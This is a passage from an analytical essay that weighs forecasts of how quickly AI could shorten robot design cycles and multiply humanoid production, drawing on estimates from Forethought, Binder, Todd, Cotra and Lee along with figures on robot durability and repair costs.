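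Building a similar cluster elsewhere would be slow. Zhao says China's took decades and "happened to meet the moment humanoid robots took off". Zhang counts 3,000 to 4,000 car-parts suppliers in Wuhu, the city where Chery is based. Foreign investment can speed this up. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which opened in 2019, did so by encouraging designers, factories and suppliers to work close together.

Individual Western suppliers, such as Protolabs and the Belgian metalworking firm Provan, have matched some of the clusters' speed by keeping spare capacity. Each handles only a few of the processes needed to build a robot, so a team would still need a nearby source of joints, motors and magnets.

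Companies can also buy finished parts from the cluster without moving there. Disney's walking robot of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, uses Unitree components to move its neck and legs, Huang reports. A team that buys a standard joint this way waits for long-distance shipping once, but if the joint needs a different gear or housing, the team waits again for every revision.

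## Estimates of the total speed-up

Few forecasters have estimated how much AI would speed up robot design. Most estimate how fast the number of robots could grow, and the two are easy to confuse because both are usually given as doubling times. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same distinction for computer chips. AI could design better chips, which would take many months to reach customers, or robots could build more chip factories, which would take years.

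### How fast robot designs improve now

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is unusual in giving a rate for robot technology, which it guesses doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. The robot figure describes current progress, and the essay does not estimate how much AI would speed that up.

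Two price comparisons in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* allow a rough check. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, halving about every 13 months. A New York University laboratory paid around $1 million for a robot in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent now costs about $50,000, a halving every 4.6 years. Unitree's figure probably overstates progress, because the company started selling smaller and cheaper models in that period. Prices also fall as a company makes more of the same robot, so neither figure measures improvements in design alone.

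AI might also shorten lead times even before robots can do much physical work. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first, through cameras and earpieces, and to raise physical output about tenfold. It attributes a factor of two to more productive workers, three to better-run firms and two to people moving into manual jobs. For a robot team waiting on a machine shop, better organisation would probably matter most, because an order spends most of its time in a queue.

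### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought also estimates how long the world's robots would take to double in number once they could do all physical work. It assumes today's machines and unlimited AI to run them.

Forethought estimates how quickly manufacturers could double their physical capital if they made only factories and machines. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay gives these figures in billions, but the ratio is the same), so doubling it would have taken about two years. Forethought then assumes that very capable AI could run the same machines two to four times as productively, which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

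The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the level of very productive workers would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because such rapid growth in the number of robots would mean paying for new factories almost at once instead of spreading the cost over ten years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers, perhaps half the total, lowers the estimate to about a year.

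*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also starts from a $100,000 robot and finds that it would pay for itself in under six months. This agreement is weak support because the two essays use the same price and much the same method. Forethought's estimate is also less certain than its headline suggests, since the main text puts the first doubling at about a year, while the appendix settles on "a few years, rather than months or decades".

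The payback calculation holds only if the robot lasts through five months of continuous work, or about 3,650 hours. A robot that wore out sooner would not earn enough to replace itself, however good its software. Repairs would lower that threshold, but Figure 02's 1,250 hours at BMW are only about a third of it.

Forethought expects growth in the number of robots to accelerate as they become cheaper, and this forecast depends on better designs. According to the figures it collects, economy-wide production has to double about three times for costs to halve. If robots follow that pattern and production starts by doubling every year, the first four halvings of cost take three years, 18 months, nine months, and four and a half months.

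The hypothetical team could complete six 26-week prototype cycles in three years, but not even one in four and a half months. Past industries usually took years to double their production, which gave engineers time to redesign products and order new tooling. Some savings come from bulk purchases and practice, so costs would keep falling for a while without new designs. But there is good reason to doubt that costs would follow the same curve when production doubles every six weeks.

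### Growth without new technology

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gets a similar doubling time from more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings each one holds. He calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it needed no workers and reinvested everything it made. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

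The start would be slower because the economy has few robots and few spare machine tools. Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four.

Binder assumes no new technology, so his estimate would be the same even if a prototype cycle took ten years. It does require that today's machines could do the work once AI controlled them, so proof that robots need much better hands would refute it.

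*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that for humanoids to match the human population by 2050, their number would have to grow 73.5 percent a year, doubling about every 15 months for 25 years. This calculation also counts only units, so a large number of mediocre robots would satisfy it.

### Converting car factories

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories could be making about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kg at 1,500 kg each. If the factories were half as efficient at making 80 kg robots, they could produce about 850 million a year, which he rounds up to a billion.

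A machine's weight is a poor guide to how hard it is to make. Denain and Rivière calculate that a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times what the world makes now. Todd asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible it would be to convert car factories to make robots. Without car factories, he calculates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. He guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones.

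One reader of Todd's estimate guessed that a superintelligence with data from several carmakers and robot companies could plan a factory refit in a week, but that carrying out the plan would take six months. The factories would then make a million slightly improved robots a year. Physical work takes up 26 of the 27 weeks in this scenario, so an even better planner could save at most one week. But the reader also argued that bottlenecks can't be very severe if SpaceX moves about five times as fast as Blue Origin.

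Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, gave 80,000 Hours a similar argument. He noted that the best industrialists are much faster than merely good ones, which suggests that physical limits are not yet holding anyone back. If Elon Musk can expand an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He guesses from this that superintelligence could transform an economy about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War.

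The argument shows that most companies are slower than physics requires, but it can't show how close the fastest company is to the limit. SpaceX's record supports the argument less clearly than Kokotajlo suggests, since Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit 20 months before Starship. No one has measured how much better AI would manage the same physical work, so Forethought's factor of two to four, Todd's two to ten and Kokotajlo's five are all guesses.

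Denain and Rivière avoid the problem by assuming that ordinary people run the expansion. In their scenario, robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, and demand soars. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but that more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands. Their forecast starts after robots gain these abilities, so it leaves out any hardware generations needed to get there.

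In their historical data, annual American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 2.8 each year during the Second World War. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 11 years. If superintelligence made this growth five times faster, as Kokotajlo guesses, it would take a little over two years.

Banks expect far less. *Miliard humanoidów za 10 lat?*, an October 2026 article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that Goldman Sachs now forecasts sales of 6.5 million humanoids in 2035, up from 1.38 million previously. J.P. Morgan expects American factories to make about 1.5 million that year, according to Laurente-Ticong's *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035*. These are forecasts of ordinary commercial demand, without a wartime mobilisation or superintelligent managers. Goldman's nearly fivefold revision suggests that the bank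 has little firm evidence for either of its forecasts.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become "self-sufficient", meaning that it has enough robots, mines, power plants and factories to maintain itself and grow without people. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes for the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

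Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired robots. This includes time to improve the design as well as to increase production, because the robots have to become cheaper and more durable. At the current median of 21 months per generation, 10 to 20 years would be enough for about six to eleven hardware generations.

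Lee's evidence comes from machines that worked early and spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he watched small wheeled robots from a company called Starship deliver lunches on a university campus, and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown, but the robots are still far from common. Lee can't say exactly why, but suspects reliability, maintenance and low profits. He also cites Waymo's driverless cars, whose software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years before the interview but still took years to become good enough.

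Both cases show how long ordinary engineers take, but they give little evidence of how much faster very capable AI would be, which is most of what Cotra and Lee disagree about. Cotra's forecast also includes a route that doesn't need better robots, in which a superintelligence might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Some of the 40-year gap between the two forecasts is therefore unrelated to motors or gearboxes.

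### Whether today's bodies are good enough

The sceptics' argument is weakest if today's robots need only better software, because the length of a prototype cycle would then hardly matter. Cotra leans towards thinking that better software is enough, and Binder says outright that "hardware is not the bottleneck".

Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and later began using such machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

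Remote control is a good way to test a robot's hardware separately from its software, because a person does the software's job. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), people were apparently steering several Optimus robots that served drinks in October 2024, so the hardware could do that job before the software could.

The same article gives a stronger example from the start-up Physical Intelligence, which taught its robot ten household tasks, such as turning a sock inside out, by having people steer it through each task many times. The sock task alone took 176 recorded successful attempts. Working by itself, the robot succeeded only 52 percent of the time across the tasks and was usually 4 to 10 times slower than a person. Since people had already completed the tasks by steering the robot, software probably caused most of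 the failures.

Understanding AI nevertheless expects the remaining problems to take many years, perhaps decades. Many of those it lists are also software problems, such as learning new tasks without further training and planning work that lasts for hours. Very capable AI would presumably solve those first.

The evidence is less clear for hands. Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands now match or exceed human dexterity, but gives no measurements. The claim could be true of finger movement but not of touch, because robot hands have had few touch sensors. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, also warns against judging robots by demonstration videos, which may show the one success in 100 attempts.

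The history of legged robots lends the sceptics some support. People had tried to teach robots to walk by trial and error long before it worked, but a robot with conventional motors broke whenever it made a mistake, the MIT engineer Sangbae Kim told Quanta Magazine (2026). Newer actuators yield slightly under impact, so the robot survives its mistakes, and over the past decade they have become cheaper and easier to buy. "The hardware was the enabler," Kim said, though he pioneered those actuators and so has an interest in crediting them. Robot hands may now be in a similar position, because a robot can't practise for long with fingertips that fail after a few thousand grasps.

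Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argues that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity despite investors' heavy spending on their training. He expects plenty of humanoids in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither today's robots nor people. Clara Collier, the interviewer in the Asterisk debate, summarises his main point as being that we lack sensors that could record what a human hand feels. She adds the usual reply that robots could use other sensors instead, as driverless cars add lidar to their cameras.

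Another reply is to change the equipment or tools instead of improving the robot's hand. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people fitted machines with bigger knobs. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on the robot's arm. Engineers would have to design and test these knobs and tools, but they are much simpler than a robotic finger.

Durability is a more serious difficulty for the optimists, because a few hours of remote control don't test it. Lee worries about an elbow motor that grinds down within a week. How much this matters depends on the cost of repairs. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot does work worth $30 an hour and pays for itself in 1,000 hours. If a $1,000 finger assembly fails every 100 hours and another robot replaces it, repairs cost $10 an hour and the payback time rises to 1,500 hours. If the assembly lasts only 42 hours,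 the life of a 3,000-grasp sensor at Figure 02's pace, payback takes about 4,800 hours, by which time other parts would be failing too. Robots that break down often could still be worth building, but only if the worn parts are cheap or last at least a few days.

### How many generations remain

Both sides could accept the same figures for moulds, gears and wear tests and still reach very different forecasts. The table starts from the median of 21 months between hardware generations and applies two speed-ups from the hypothetical 26-week cycle. The speed-up is 1.38 times if AI only makes design ten times faster, and 2.65 times if teams also halve the time physical steps take.

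| Generations still needed | No speed-up | 1.38 times faster | 2.65 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 3 | 5.3 years | 3.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 6 | 10.5 years | 7.6 years | 4.0 years |

Halving the time spent on physical steps would cut the total by slightly less than half, while needing six generations instead of one would make it six times as long. Someone who thinks today's robots are nearly good enough could therefore accept all the sceptics' durations and still expect a short total. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble its own siblings in less than two years, Hindustan Times reports, which at today's pace is enough time for about one new generation. The table leaves out the time needed to build factories, which would delay mass use in every row.

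Anyone can look up the length of a generation, at least for companies that announce their robots. The number of generations remaining is a matter of judgement, though evidence could narrow the estimates. Cotra would like to see a graph of how robot hands improve, and to know whether $100 million would be enough to build a great hand. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair, and says a rapid rise in their number would be a sign that he is wrong.

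Recent changes in humanoid production and prices fit Cotra's view. China made more than twice as many humanoids in the first half of 2026 as the whole world did in 2025, and Unitree's prices have fallen sharply. But there is still little evidence on repair costs in daily factory work.
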